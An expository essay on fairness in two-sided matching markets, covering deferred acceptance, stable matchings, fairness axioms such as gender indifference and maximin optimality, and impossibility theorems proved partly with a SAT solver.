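# Fairness to both sides in two-sided matching: the impossibility theorems and what they mean for learned matching algorithms

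## What is a two-sided matching market, and why does a stable matching favour one side?

A two-sided matching market has two separate groups, such as applicants and employers, and each member of one group needs a partner from the other. Applicants care where they work, and employers care whom they hire. Prices do not determine who is matched with whom, because wages and other terms are fixed in advance and people take them into account when deciding whom they prefer. The theory begins with *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley, 2013), a reprint of a short 1962 article. Gale and Shapley started with colleges that each admit many students, then simplified the problem to two groups of equal size in which everyone gets exactly one partner. They described the simpler version in terms of marriage, which is why much of the literature still refers to men and women.

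Side A is the applicants (a1, a2, ...) and side B is the employers (b1, b2, ...), each with one vacancy. Everyone ranks everyone on the other side from best to worst, without ties or omissions. The complete list of these rankings is a preference profile. A matching pairs each member of A with one member of B, and each member of B with one member of A. A matching rule, also called a mechanism or an algorithm in the literature, is a procedure that returns one matching for every preference profile. *Analysis of One-to-One Matching Mechanisms via SAT Solving* (Endriss, 2020) gives the number of possible profiles with n people on each side as (n!)²ⁿ. With three on each side, there are six possible matchings but 46,656 profiles. With four on each side, there are about 110 billion profiles. If a condition must hold for every profile, a rule that violates it on just one fails the condition.

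Suppose a1 works for b1 and a2 works for b2, but a1 would rather work for b2, and b2 would rather have a1. Then a1 and b2 are a blocking pair, because they are not matched and each prefers the other to their current partner. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pair. Stability does not require anyone to be pleased with their match. An applicant may detest the job and the matching can still be stable, as long as every employer the applicant would prefer has hired someone it prefers to that applicant.

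### Three stable matchings from one set of preferences

Gale and Shapley's article contains a profile that will serve as Example 1, with the names changed to fit the notation here.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | b1 | b2 | b3 |
| a2 | b2 | b3 | b1 |
| a3 | b3 | b1 | b2 |
| b1 | a2 | a3 | a1 |
| b2 | a3 | a1 | a2 |
| b3 | a1 | a2 | a3 |

Their procedure for finding a stable matching is deferred acceptance, in which one side proposes to the other. In each round, every proposer without a held offer proposes to their most preferred person among those who have not yet rejected them. Each receiver tentatively holds the best offer so far and rejects the others, but can replace the held offer if a better one arrives in a later round. When no rejected proposers remain, the held offers become final.

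When side A proposes in Example 1, a1 makes an offer to b1, a2 to b2 and a3 to b3. Each member of B holds the only offer they have, so the procedure ends after one round. Every member of A gets their first choice, but b1, b2 and b3 are all matched with the partners they rank last. The matching is still stable, because no member of A would prefer a different partner.

If side B proposes instead, b1 makes an offer to a2, b2 to a3 and b3 to a1 in the first round. Again nobody receives two offers, but this time everyone in B gets their first choice and everyone in A gets their last.

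There is a third stable matching, and deferred acceptance finds it from neither side: a1 with b2, a2 with b3, a3 with b1. Everyone gets a second choice. To upset it, a1 would have to win over b1, the only employer a1 likes better, but b1 now has a3 and ranks a1 last. The same check works for a2 and a3. The other three matchings all fail:

- If a1 has b1, a2 has b3 and a3 has b2, then a3 and b1 block.
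- If a1 has b2, a2 has b1 and a3 has b3, then a2 and b3 block.
- If a1 has b3, a2 has b2 and a3 has b1, then a1 and b2 block.

So half of the six matchings are stable, and they differ only in who does well out of them.

Example 1 doesn't show a rejection. *Stable Allocations and the Practice of Market Design* (2012), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background to the economics prize that Shapley shared with Alvin Roth, has an example that does. Four medical students, on side A, want internships in four hospital departments, on side B.

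| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | surgery | oncology | dermatology | pediatrics |
| Student 2 | surgery | dermatology | oncology | pediatrics |
| Student 3 | surgery | oncology | pediatrics | dermatology |
| Student 4 | dermatology | pediatrics | oncology | surgery |
| Surgery | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Oncology | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Dermatology | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Pediatrics | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

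When the departments propose, surgery and oncology both propose to student 4, who keeps oncology. Surgery then proposes to student 3, and the procedure ends with three departments getting their first choice and surgery its second. Student 2 gets pediatrics, a last choice. When the students propose, students 1, 2 and 3 all apply to surgery, which keeps student 3. Student 1 then applies to oncology and student 2 to dermatology, which drops student 4 to take student 2, and student 4 goes to pediatrics. Every student now has a first or second choice. Student 3 is matched with surgery both times, but every other student does better when the students propose, and every other department does worse.

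The result is stable for any set of preferences. If a proposer prefers some receiver to their final partner, they must already have asked that receiver and been rejected. The receiver rejected them for a better offer and would only have given that offer up for a better one, so the receiver would not want to switch. The procedure must end because no proposer asks the same receiver twice, and Gale and Shapley put the limit at n² − 2n + 2 rounds.

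### Why one side's best is the other side's worst

In both examples the proposing side does better. Gale and Shapley proved that this always happens, because the matching that results gives every proposer the best partner they have in any stable matching. Call two people achievable for each other if at least one stable matching pairs them, and let side A propose. Suppose, for contradiction, that an achievable partner rejects someone in A, and consider the first time this happens, when b1 rejects a1 in order to hold a2. No achievable partner has rejected a2 before then, and a2 proposes in order of preference, so a2 prefers b1 to any other achievable partner. Now consider a stable matching that pairs a1 with b1. In it a2 has someone else but would rather have b1, and b1 prefers a2 to a1. So a2 and b1 block the matching, which contradicts its stability. Therefore no proposer is ever rejected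 by an achievable partner, and each ends with the best one.

This matching, called A-optimal, is also the worst stable matching for every member of B. Echenique, Immorlica and Vazirani give a short proof in *Two-Sided Markets*. Suppose b1 is matched with a1 in the A-optimal matching and with a2 in another stable matching. Because b1 is the best partner a1 can have in any stable matching, a1 has a worse partner in the second matching and would rather have b1. Since that matching is stable, b1 must prefer a2 to a1. Every member of B whose partner changes therefore does better in any other stable matching. The same holds with the sides swapped when B proposes.

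When only stable matchings are considered, interests conflict between the two sides, not within them. This is surprising, because applicants compete with one another for the same good jobs. Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, pointed out that all the applicants agree on which stable matching is best for them, and so do all the employers. These two matchings are the same only when the participants' preferences allow a single stable matching, in which case it makes no difference who proposes.

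The stable matchings are ordered between the two extremes. One ranks above another if every member of A likes it at least as well. By the argument about objections, every member of B then likes it at most as well, so B's ranking is the reverse of A's. In Example 1, the top matching gives everyone in A their first choice, the middle one gives everyone on both sides their second choice, and the bottom one gives everyone in B their first choice.

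Stable matchings can't always be ranked in a single order from best to worst for side A. Gale and Shapley mention the smallest possible conflict, in which a1 prefers b1 and a2 prefers b2, but b1 prefers a2 and b2 prefers a1. Suppose a market with four people on each side consists of two such conflicts, and everyone ranks the people in their own half above those in the other. Each half has two stable matchings, one better for A and one better for B, so the whole market has four. In two of these four, one half of A gets its first choices and the other half gets its second choices. Neither of these two ranks above the other, since some members of A prefer each. Both rank below the matching in which all of A get their first choices and above the one in which all of A get their second choices.

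That diamond shape is a small lattice, an ordered collection in which any two members have a lowest member above both and a highest member below both. The stable matchings of any profile form a lattice, and Roth (2007), in *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*, retells John Conway's explanation of why. Suppose there are two stable matchings, and each member of A points at whichever of their two partners they prefer. No two of them can point at the same person. If a1 and a2 both pointed at b1, then b1 would prefer one of them, say a1, and a1 and b1 would block the matching that gives b1 to a2. The pointing therefore produces a matching, which is also stable, and every member of A likes it at least as much as either original matching. If they point at their less preferred partners instead, they produce the corresponding matching below. A's optimum is the top of the lattice and B's is the bottom,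 and deferred acceptance always returns one of these two, even when there are other stable matchings between them.

### Why anyone wants stability, and who can safely tell the truth

Stability matters even though a stable matching can give everyone on one side their last choice, mostly because the members of a blocking pair can leave their assigned partners for each other. Suppose a clearinghouse put student 1 in pediatrics, but student 1 preferred dermatology and was dermatology's favourite applicant. A telephone call between them would undo the assignment. Other people would then lose their partners, and fewer would take part the next year.

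The market for new doctors in the United States is the standard case. Roth's 2007 survey describes how hospitals competed by hiring earlier and earlier, until by 1945 they usually hired almost two years before a student graduated. When the medical schools stopped this, hospitals began making offers that students had to answer immediately. In the early 1950s the medical associations set up a central clearinghouse. The algorithm first proposed for it could produce unstable matchings, and they dropped it at the last minute. The one they used from 1952 gives the same result as deferred acceptance with the hospitals proposing. Participation was voluntary, but nearly all positions went through the clearinghouse for several decades. Roth attributed this to the stability of its matchings. One market's history could have other explanations, but according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, his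 comparison of British regions that had adopted different algorithms for young doctors strengthened the case.

The argument is weaker where people cannot leave their matches. Roth's 1982 paper gives the example of American high-school athletes, who sign a letter of intent with one college and may not keep negotiating with others. Once the athlete has signed, a blocking pair cannot leave their current matches for each other.

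The matching also depends on the rankings people submit. When side A proposes, no member of A can gain by submitting a false ranking, whatever everyone else submits. The proof in Echenique and colleagues uses the fact that if a matching gives some members of A better partners than the A-optimal matching does, it has a blocking pair whose A member is not among those who gained. If a1 gained by lying, a1 could not be in that pair, so both of its members would have ranked truthfully. The pair would then block the matching under the submitted rankings too, which deferred acceptance rules out.

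The receiving side has no such protection. In the four-student example with the departments proposing, student 4 can gain by falsely ranking surgery, their fourth choice, above oncology, their third. Student 4 then keeps surgery and rejects oncology. Oncology goes to student 1, who drops dermatology, and dermatology goes to student 2, who drops pediatrics. Student 1 rejects pediatrics, which then proposes to student 4, who accepts and drops surgery. Surgery goes to student 3. Student 4 ends up with pediatrics, their true second choice, instead of oncology, and the matching is the same one the students would have reached by proposing themselves.

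Such a lie takes luck or a lot of knowledge about other people's rankings. It is impossible in Example 1, because each receiver gets only one offer and has no other to turn down. Roth and Elliott Peranson ran simulations, partly on data from the doctors' clearinghouse, and found that very few people in a large market could gain by lying. Still, Roth proved in 1982 that no rule which always returns a stable matching makes honesty the best policy for everyone on both sides. His theorem is about honesty, not fairness. Endriss notes that, with complete rankings, it applies when each side has at least three people.

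Someone therefore has to choose which side proposes, and that side gets the better matching and can safely report its true preferences. The Academy asks, "for whose benefit is the algorithm operated?" For admissions, Gale and Shapley chose the students because colleges exist for them. Roth made the same choice for a more practical reason, which was that a college ranking applicants by grades and exam scores, under laws against discrimination, has less room to lie undetected than a student does. It therefore makes sense to leave the incentive to lie with the colleges. Designers have tended to favour applicants in practice, though the Academy observes that a planner could reject the matchings that are best for either side and pick a stable matching that meets some criterion of fairness.

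## What would it mean for a rule to treat both sides fairly?

A planner who rejects both the matching that is best for one side and the matching that is best for the other needs a standard for choosing something else. Donald Knuth, in his book on stable marriage, complained that deferred acceptance favours the proposing side: "Such injustice is too shocking for the present day." *A fair procedure in a marriage market* (Kuvalekar and Romero-Medina, 2024) quotes the remark as a reason to look for a better procedure. *On the existence of fair matching algorithms* (Masarani and Gokturk, 1989) defines fairness by four axioms: gender indifference, peer indifference, maximin optimality and stability.

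Three of the matching axioms draw on John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which imagines people choosing the rules of their society without knowing who in it they will be. These people would not agree to a rule that rewards someone for a label, since they might get the wrong label. In matching, this idea becomes gender indifference and peer indifference. Rawls argued that they would also look first at how the worst-off person fares, since they might be that person, and this idea becomes maximin optimality. The axioms leave out Rawls's qualifications that society must stay liberal and take due account of future generations, which Bilancini, Boncinelli and Newton mention in *Evolution and Rawlsian social choice in matching* (2020). Another axiom, stability, comes from Gale and Shapley.

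### Two axioms about labels

In a matching market everyone has a letter, which says which side they are on, and a number, which tells them apart from the others on that side. Gender indifference concerns the letter. Take any profile and let the sides change places: b1 gets a1's old ranking, with each b in it turned into the a of the same number, a1 gets b1's old ranking in the same way, and so on for the others. Write p for the first profile, p′ for the second, and μ(p) for the matching that the rule returns for p. In Endriss's formulation, the rule is gender-indifferent if, for every profile and all i and j,

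(aᵢ, bⱼ) ∈ μ(p) implies (aⱼ, bᵢ) ∈ μ(p′).

So if the people change places in the input, they change places in the output.

Deferred acceptance with side A proposing violates gender indifference in Example 1. It gives everyone in A their first choice, the employer of the same number. After the two sides exchange rankings, a1 ranks b2 first, a2 ranks b3 first and a3 ranks b1 first. The rule forms those pairs, so A gets its first choices again. Gender indifference requires the rule to keep a1 with b1, a2 with b2 and a3 with b3. B would then get its first choices, because it now has A's old rankings.

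Peer indifference, which most of the literature calls anonymity, requires that people's numbers not affect whom they are matched with. If π renames people within their own side, the rule must return the old matching with the new names, so that μ(πp) = πμ(p). Deferred acceptance satisfies this because it uses people's rankings and never their numbers. A rule under which a1 picks a partner, then a2 picks from those who remain, and so on, violates it. If a1 and a2 both want b1, then a1 gets b1 but would lose b1 by trading numbers with a2.

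A rule can also satisfy gender indifference but break peer indifference. One example is the rule that always pairs a1 with b1, a2 with b2, and so on, regardless of their preferences. Swapping the two sides doesn't change the matching, but each person's partner depends on their number.

Bubboloni, Gori and Meo (2025), in *Resolute and symmetric mechanisms for two-sided matching problems*, compare such axioms by the relabellings that a rule must respect. With n people on each side, 2(n!)² relabellings either keep everyone on their own side or swap the two sides entirely, or 72 when n is three. Gender indifference requires a rule to respect one of these, which swaps a1 with b1, a2 with b2 and a3 with b3. Peer indifference requires it to respect the 36 that keep everyone on their own side. Full symmetry, the strongest condition of this kind, requires it to respect all 72.

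Full symmetry implies both peer indifference and gender indifference, and Bubboloni and colleagues prove that the two together imply full symmetry. Any relabelling that exchanges the sides is the standard exchange followed by some renaming within the sides, so a rule that respects both steps respects the relabelling. Gender indifference treats employer b1 as the counterpart of applicant a1 only because of the numbering, but once peer indifference holds, any other way of pairing the names would work equally well.

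A rule that may return several matchings can easily achieve full symmetry by returning all the stable ones. Choosing just one of them without using a label is difficult.

### The worst-off person and the blocking pair

For maximin optimality, give each person the rank of their partner, 1 for a first choice and n for a last. The largest of these 2n numbers is the worst rank of the matching. A matching M is maximin optimal if it minimises

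max rankᵢ(M(i)), taken over every person i in A and B,

and a rule satisfies the axiom if it returns such a matching for every profile. *What Pareto-Efficiency Adjustments Cannot Fix* (2025) applies the same measure to school places, though it counts only the students' ranks.

In Example 1, the matching that gives everyone their second choice has a worst rank of 2. Each of the other five matchings leaves someone with their third choice, so deferred acceptance also violates this axiom, whichever side proposes.

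The minimum is over all matchings, including unstable ones. Kuvalekar and Romero-Medina point this out because a weaker criterion, which compares only stable matchings, is also named after Rawls. Bilancini and colleagues call the matchings that meet this weaker criterion Rawlsian stable. A rule can always satisfy both it and stability, since some stable matching must have the lowest worst rank among the stable ones.

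The stability axiom requires a rule to return a stable matching for every profile. The rule that lets a1 pick first also fails this axiom. Endriss gives a profile in which B has its rankings from Example 1, a1 ranks b1 first, a2 ranks b2 first, and a3 ranks b1 first and b3 second. a1 takes b1 before a3 picks, so a3 gets b3. But b1 ranks a3 above a1, so a3 and b1 block this matching.

The moral idea behind stability is that a3 has a legitimate complaint, because a3 envies a1 and b1 would rather have a3 than a1. Economists call such envy justified, and *On Achieving Leximin Fairness and Stability in Many-to-One Matchings* (2020) equates stability with the absence of justified envy.

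### Fair procedures and fair results

Gender indifference and peer indifference are procedural conditions that restrict how the output may change when the names in the input change. They don't require that anyone get a good partner. Maximin optimality and the sex-equality cost both concern the resulting matching. The sex-equality cost is the absolute difference between the two sides' summed ranks of their partners. In Example 1, it is |3 − 9| = 6 when A proposes and 0 when everyone gets their second choice.

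A procedure can be fair in this sense and still produce a lopsided result. *Royal Processions* (Bade and Root, 2023) describes a gender-indifferent rule that first lets a1 and b1 take their first choices, with a special provision for when only one of them wants the other. Suppose a1 takes b3 and b1 takes a2. Because b1's partner has the lower number, the remaining members of B pick their partners in turn, and the remaining members of A have no say. If a1's partner had the lower number, the remaining members of A would pick instead. Swapping the sides in the input also swaps which side picks, so the rule satisfies the axiom. Bade and Root remark that someone who knew nothing about the tastes of a1 and b1 might accept this as an even chance, while someone better informed might find it highly unfair. They therefore require the same symmetry among the people left after each round.

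Lotteries raise the same problem. Klaus and Klijn (2004), in *Procedurally Fair and Stable Matching*, judge a lottery by its procedure alone, citing Rawls's remark that after a series of fair bets the distribution of cash is fair, whatever it is. In one lottery they study, a person drawn at random discards every stable matching except those that give them their best stable partner, and the draws continue until one matching remains. They apply this lottery to a profile that is Example 1 with the names changed, and the first draw determines the matching. Everyone on the drawn person's side gets their first choice, so the matching that gives everyone their second choice is never selected.

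An unfair procedure can also produce a fair result. Suppose applicants a1 and a2 both rank employer b1 first, and employers b1 and b2 both rank a2 first. In either possible matching, each side gets one first choice and one second choice, so the sex-equality cost is zero and the worst rank is 2. A rule that always picks the matching a1 prefers therefore does as well as possible on both measures. But it matches b1 with a1, even though b1 prefers a2, only because a1 is the applicant numbered 1.

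The two measures of the result can disagree as well. In the smallest conflict from the previous section, with two people on each side, both matchings have a worst rank of 2. Maximin optimality therefore allows either, although each gives one side all its first choices and the other side none. *Fair Stable Matching Meets Correlated Preferences* (2022) warns that the stable matching with the lowest worst rank and the one with the lowest total of ranks can both substantially favour one side. Some designers therefore pursue a fair procedure and a fair result as separate goals, as the title of *Fair Procedures for Fair Stable Marriage Outcomes* suggests.

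### A rival definition of neutrality between the sides

Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2009), in *Manipulation and gender neutrality in stable marriage procedures*, call a rule gender neutral if "when we swap the men with the women, we get the same result". To make any stable rule neutral, they propose computing a signature for each side, a string of digits that records the side's rankings independently of names. The signatures determine which side takes which role. With deferred acceptance, for instance, the side with the larger signature would propose, whatever its label.

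Endriss, discussing a later version of this work, takes the definition to mean μ(p) = μ(p′), so that the rule forms the same pairs of names before and after the exchange. But a rule could meet this condition and still greatly favour one side. In Example 2, side B has the same rankings as in Example 1, but a1 ranks b2, b3, b1 in that order, a2 ranks b3, b1, b2, and a3 ranks b1, b2, b3. Each applicant's ranking is now that of the employer with the same number, with the letters exchanged. So p and p′ are the same profile, and μ(p) = μ(p′) holds whatever the rule does. The condition would therefore allow a rule to give everyone in A their first choice and everyone in B their second.

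Pini and colleagues may have meant something stronger. They say that deferred acceptance is not neutral because swapping the sides produces the women's best matching instead of the men's. This suggests that by "the same result" they mean that the same people are matched, which would make their condition gender indifference. But then their 2009 proof has a gap. They argue that if the two signatures are equal, there is only one stable matching, so the roles can't matter. In Example 1, however, both sides have the signature 123231312 and there are three stable matchings. With deferred acceptance, whichever side has the label A would propose and get its first choices. Their method therefore doesn't always meet the condition on this stronger reading, and the weaker reading doesn't guarantee fairness.

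### Are the four axioms minimal?

Masarani and Gokturk described their axioms as minimal but conceded that the set is in a sense too strong. For comparison, minimal optimality, a condition defined by Bubboloni and colleagues, requires only that at least one person avoid their last choice, so at most one matching fails it for any profile. Stability is far more demanding. It implies that no other matching could make someone better off without making anyone worse off, which in turn implies minimal optimality.

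The axioms about labels are the closest to minimal, but gender indifference assumes that the two sides have equal standing. Gale and Shapley rejected that assumption for colleges and students. Bade and Root accept that it can make sense to treat schools as objects to be allocated, but they see no reason to treat men and women on a dating app differently, and they would give refugees and host families an equal say in Britain's Homes for Ukraine scheme. Bubboloni and colleagues add that swapping the two sides makes little sense when they differ in size.

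Maximin optimality is easier to reject. A utilitarian would object that it may make many people much worse off to move one person up a single place. Rawls replies that someone who might turn out to be that person would want the protection. A more technical objection is that a single person can make the axiom useless. Kuvalekar and Romero-Medina raise this for markets where some people stay single, and they respond by counting only those who have partners. But the problem can also arise when everyone has a partner. If every employer ranks a1 last, whoever hires a1 gets their last choice, so every matching has a worst rank of n and is maximin optimal. One remedy is leximin, which breaks such ties by looking at the next-worst-off person, and then the next.

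Ranks are also a crude measure of how well people do. Klaus and Klijn call Masarani and Gokturk's approach cardinal, and the axiom does treat ranks as amounts, since it counts a third choice as equally bad for everyone. Bilancini and colleagues use payoffs instead. In one of their examples, with two people on each side, the best stable matching for side A gives b1 a payoff of 2, while the best one for side B gives everyone at least 5. The second is clearly better for whoever is worst off, but in both matchings the worst anyone gets is their second choice, so the axiom doesn't favour either. Its defenders can reply that a clearinghouse usually has only rankings.

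Researchers disagree about whether a definition of fairness should include stability. *Fair Stable Matching* (2026) treats stability and fairness as separate requirements and looks for a matching that meets both. Bade and Root drop stability altogether. They argue that dating-app users would find it hard to rearrange their matches, and that the British government could make refugees' residency permits conditional on staying with the assigned host. Bubboloni and colleagues likewise think that other properties matter more than stability when an authority imposes the matching.

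This answers the practical case for stability, but a3 still has a complaint against a matching that gives b1 to a1, even if a3 can't act on it. The strength of the complaint depends on why b1 prefers a3. If b1 is a school that gives priority to children who live nearby, its ranking reflects a claim that a3 has and a1 lacks. An employer's ranking may reflect only taste or prejudice. *Rawlsian equity* (2026), which concerns the assignment of objects to people, shows that stability can express a Rawlsian idea when the rankings suit that purpose. It constructs each object's priority ranking from the people's own preferences and a tie-breaking order. An assignment is then free of what the paper calls Rawlsian envy if and only if it has no blocking pair. In a two-sided market, the planner can't construct the rankings this way and has to take them as given.

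Stability can also harm the worst-off. In school choice with n students, *What Pareto-Efficiency Adjustments Cannot Fix* finds that even under rules designed to improve on stable matchings for the students, the worst rank any student receives can be n/2 times the minimum possible. Masarani and Gokturk accepted this kind of harm when they relaxed their definition of fairness to give stability priority over maximin optimality. Some preference profiles that had admitted no fair algorithm admitted one under the relaxed definition, but others still did not.

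## Why can no rule satisfy these conditions at once?

Masarani and Gokturk call a matching algorithm fair if it satisfies gender indifference, peer indifference, maximin optimality and stability. They proved that a fair algorithm exists for some preference profiles but not for others. A matching rule has to return a matching for every profile, so no rule is fair on all of them.

*Matching Algorithms* (Ren, Xia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of matching in economics and computer science, cites this result as proof that no solution guarantees fairness for both sides under a minimal set of axioms. That wording is too loose, because it suggests that every market must treat somebody unfairly. The theorem allows for markets in which one matching meets all four conditions, and rules out only a single procedure that finds such a matching whatever the preferences are. It also concerns only these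 four axioms, not fairness in general. The survey then turns to algorithms trained on biased data, which is a separate problem, because the theorem takes everyone's ranking as given and the conflict arises even when all the rankings are accurate.

Gender indifference and peer indifference compare a rule's matchings on different profiles, so it is not obvious what it means for a single profile to admit a fair rule. Once a rule assigns a matching to one profile, the two axioms determine its matching for every relabelled version of that profile. This causes a difficulty only if some relabelling leaves the profile unchanged. The rule must then return the same matching, so the relabelling must leave the matching unchanged too.

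Masarani and Gokturk developed a test for whether a given profile admits a fair algorithm. A general result by Bubboloni and colleagues leads to a test that can be done by hand in small markets. The test is to list the relabellings that leave the profile unchanged, then look for a stable and maximin optimal matching that all of them also leave unchanged. A fair rule exists exactly when every profile has such a matching, so a single profile without one is enough to show that no fair rule exists.

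Example 1 passes the test. Its only matching that is both stable and maximin optimal gives everyone their second choice. Any relabelling that leaves the profile unchanged preserves these two properties, so it must leave this matching unchanged too. Two more profiles show how the test can fail.

### Stability against the worst-off person

The first conflict has nothing to do with labels. Take this profile:

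| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | b1 | b2 | b3 |
| a2 | b1 | b3 | b2 |
| a3 | b3 | b1 | b2 |
| b1 | a1 | a2 | a3 |
| b2 | a1 | a3 | a2 |
| b3 | a3 | a1 | a2 |

Applicant a1 and employer b1 rank each other first, so they block any matching that separates them. The same goes for a3 and b3. That leaves a2 and b2, who rank each other last. The profile therefore has exactly one stable matching, and its worst rank is 3.

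Suppose instead that a1 works for b2, a2 works for b1, and a3 stays with b3. Both a2 and b2 rise from their last choice to their first, while a1 and b1 drop from their first choice to their second. This is the only matching that gives nobody their third choice. Since b2 ranks a2 last and a3 ranks b2 last, b2 must be matched with a1, and since b3 ranks a2 last, a2 must be matched with b1. Maximin optimality therefore requires this matching. But a1 and b1 still prefer each other to their new partners, so they block it, and no rule can satisfy both axioms on this profile.

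The two sides fare equally well in each matching. Their summed ranks are 5 and 5 in the stable matching and 4 and 4 in the other, so the sex-equality cost is zero in both. The conflict is between a1 and b1 and the pair a2 and b2, and each pair has one member from each side. Stability in effect gives a1 and b1 a right to be matched to each other, which leaves a2 and b2 worse off.

The same conflict occurs in larger markets. If we add a4 and b4, who rank each other first and whom everyone else ranks last, any stable matching must pair them. a2 and b2 still get their third choices, even though another matching would give everyone their first or second choice. The conflict can't occur with two people on each side. If some matching gives everyone their first choice, it is the only stable one. If none does, every matching has a worst rank of 2, so all of them are maximin optimal.

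Masarani and Gokturk found it paradoxical that, because of this conflict, even an algorithm that produces what they call the mutual agreement match cannot be fair. By this they presumably mean a stable matching that is best for both sides at once, as in the profile above. Deferred acceptance produces that matching whichever side proposes, so there is no need to choose between the sides, but the result still doesn't satisfy all four axioms.

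They relaxed the definition by giving stability priority over maximin optimality. The natural way to do this is to require only a Rawlsian stable matching, meaning the best stable matching for the worst-off. Bilancini and colleagues cite the 1989 article when they define that term. The profile above now allows a fair outcome. It has only one stable matching, so that matching is Rawlsian, and every relabelling that preserves the profile must also preserve the matching. The mutual agreement algorithm also becomes fair under the relaxed definition.

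Such matchings are also practical to find. Kuvalekar and Romero-Medina give a procedure in which both sides propose in every round. It always produces a stable matching, which is Rawlsian when the two sides are equal in number. The procedure runs in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of people. Relaxing the definition resolves the conflict with maximin optimality, but Masarani and Gokturk found that some profiles, including Example 2, still admit no fair algorithm.

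### Stability against equal treatment of the sides

Endriss proved that when each side has three or more people, no rule is both stable and gender-indifferent. His proof needs only one profile, Example 2. Each cell below gives the applicant's rank for the employer, followed by the employer's rank for the applicant:

| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| a2 | 2, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
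| a3 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 3, 3 |

This is the profile that stays exactly as it was when the two sides exchange places. There are six matchings a rule could return:

| Matching | Ranks that a1, a2, a3 give their partners | Ranks that b1, b2, b3 give their partners | Why the rule can't return it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1–b1, a2–b2, a3–b3 | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | a1 and b2 block |
| a1–b1, a2–b3, a3–b2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2 | a1 and b3 block |
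| a1–b2, a2–b1, a3–b3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | a3 and b2 block |
| a1–b3, a2–b2, a3–b1 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 3, 1 | a2 and b1 block |
| a1–b2, a2–b3, a3–b1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | exchanging the sides gives the next matching |
| a1–b3, a2–b1, a3–b2 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | exchanging the sides gives the previous matching |

The first four matchings in the table are unstable. In the first, for instance, a1 prefers b2 to b1, and b2 prefers a1 to a2. The last two are stable. Suppose the rule returns a1–b2, a2–b3, a3–b1. Gender indifference requires it to return b1–a2, b2–a3, b3–a1 after the exchange, which is the last matching in the table. But the exchange leaves the profile unchanged, and a rule returns only one matching for each profile. Starting from the last matching leads to the same contradiction.

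In each of the first four matchings, every applicant does as well as the employer with the same number. These are the only matchings that treat the sides alike in the sense of gender indifference, and all of them are unstable. Unlike Example 1, this example has no stable compromise between the best matching for A and the best for B.

Bade and Root prove the incompatibility for three couples using essentially the same profile, with the numbers 2 and 3 swapped on both sides. They conclude that stability "forces the designer to introduce asymmetry where none exists". The two sides of Example 2 differ only in their letters, so nothing in the preferences could justify favoring one side, but a stable rule must do so because it has to return a single matching. A lottery that chose each of the two stable matchings with equal probability would not have this problem.

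Stability and gender indifference conflict only on some of the profiles that are their own mirror image, and such profiles are rare. When a profile differs from its mirror image, a rule can pick any stable matching for the profile and the mirrored matching for its mirror image, which satisfies gender indifference on both. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a stable rule must favour applicants everywhere or employers everywhere. The advantage in Example 2 is also modest, since one side gets its first choices and the other its second.

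In the table of six matchings, only the last two give nobody their third choice. Maximin optimality therefore allows only those two, and gender indifference forbids both. No rule can satisfy these two axioms together, even if it ignores stability. The relaxed definition of fairness, which looks for the best stable matching for the worst-off person, fails for the same reason. Both stable matchings have a worst rank of 2, so the definition doesn't favor either. Kuvalekar and Romero-Medina's procedure has to end in one of the two, and it violates gender indifference on this profile either way.

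### From three people a side to any number

Endriss's Preservation Theorem extends the impossibility proof from markets with three applicants and three employers to larger ones. For the two axioms here, the idea is to show that any rule that satisfies both with four people on each side would contain a rule that satisfies both with three.

Suppose a stable, gender-indifferent rule exists for four people a side. Take any profile with three a side and add two newcomers, a4 and b4. Each of the original six ranks the newcomer on the other side last. The newcomers rank each other first, and then a4 ranks b3, b2, b1 while b4 ranks a3, a2, a1. Because the rule is stable and a4 and b4 are each other's first choice, it must pair them in this enlarged profile. Removing that pair leaves a matching of the original six people.

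This procedure is a rule for three people a side, and it inherits both properties:

- If two of the original six people blocked the smaller matching, they would also block the larger one, which is stable.
- The newcomers' rankings mirror each other, so it makes no difference whether the sides change places before the newcomers arrive or afterwards. The smaller rule is therefore gender-indifferent because the larger one is.

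But Example 2 shows that no such rule exists for three people a side, so none exists for four. The same argument then excludes every larger number.

The theorem itself is more general. Endriss defines a formal language with basic statements such as "a1 ranks b2 above b3 in this profile" and "the rule matches a1 with b2 in this profile". An axiom is universal if this language can express it as a condition on all profiles and all people, without claiming that something exists. Stability, gender indifference and the requirement that nobody can gain by lying are universal. The theorem also uses top-stability, a weak form of stability that requires a rule to pair any two people who rank each other first. If a top-stable rule for n people on each side satisfies a given set of universal axioms, then so does some top-stable rule for n − 1. It follows that an impossibility for stable rules, once established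 at one size, holds at all larger sizes.

Not every reasonable condition behaves like this. Endriss considers the demand that at least one person on each side get their first choice. A rule can meet it with three people a side but not with two. The demand isn't universal, because it asserts that some such person exists. The formal language can't express peer indifference, because it has no way to say that two people on the same side have exchanged names. A rule can also satisfy peer indifference and gender indifference together with three people a side but not with two.

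Endriss found his proof with a SAT solver, a program that takes a list of statements about true-or-false variables and determines whether they can all be true at once. He assigned one variable to each combination of a profile, an applicant and an employer, to record whether the rule pairs those two people in that profile. With three people on each side, there are 46,656 profiles and nine possible pairs in each, so he needed 419,904 variables. Stability, gender indifference and the requirement that the rule return a proper matching came to about 1.4 million statements. On an ordinary desktop computer, a script wrote out the statements in nine seconds, and the solver took another two seconds to establish that they can't all be true.

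A reader given only this verdict would have to trust both the script and the solver. Endriss therefore ran a second program, which took 19 seconds to extract 13 statements that already contradict one another. Seven require the rule to return a matching for Example 2, four apply stability and two apply gender indifference. The last six correspond to the six rows of the table above, so a reader can check the proof without a computer. The Preservation Theorem makes the method practical, because with four people a side the same encoding would need about 1.76 trillion variables.

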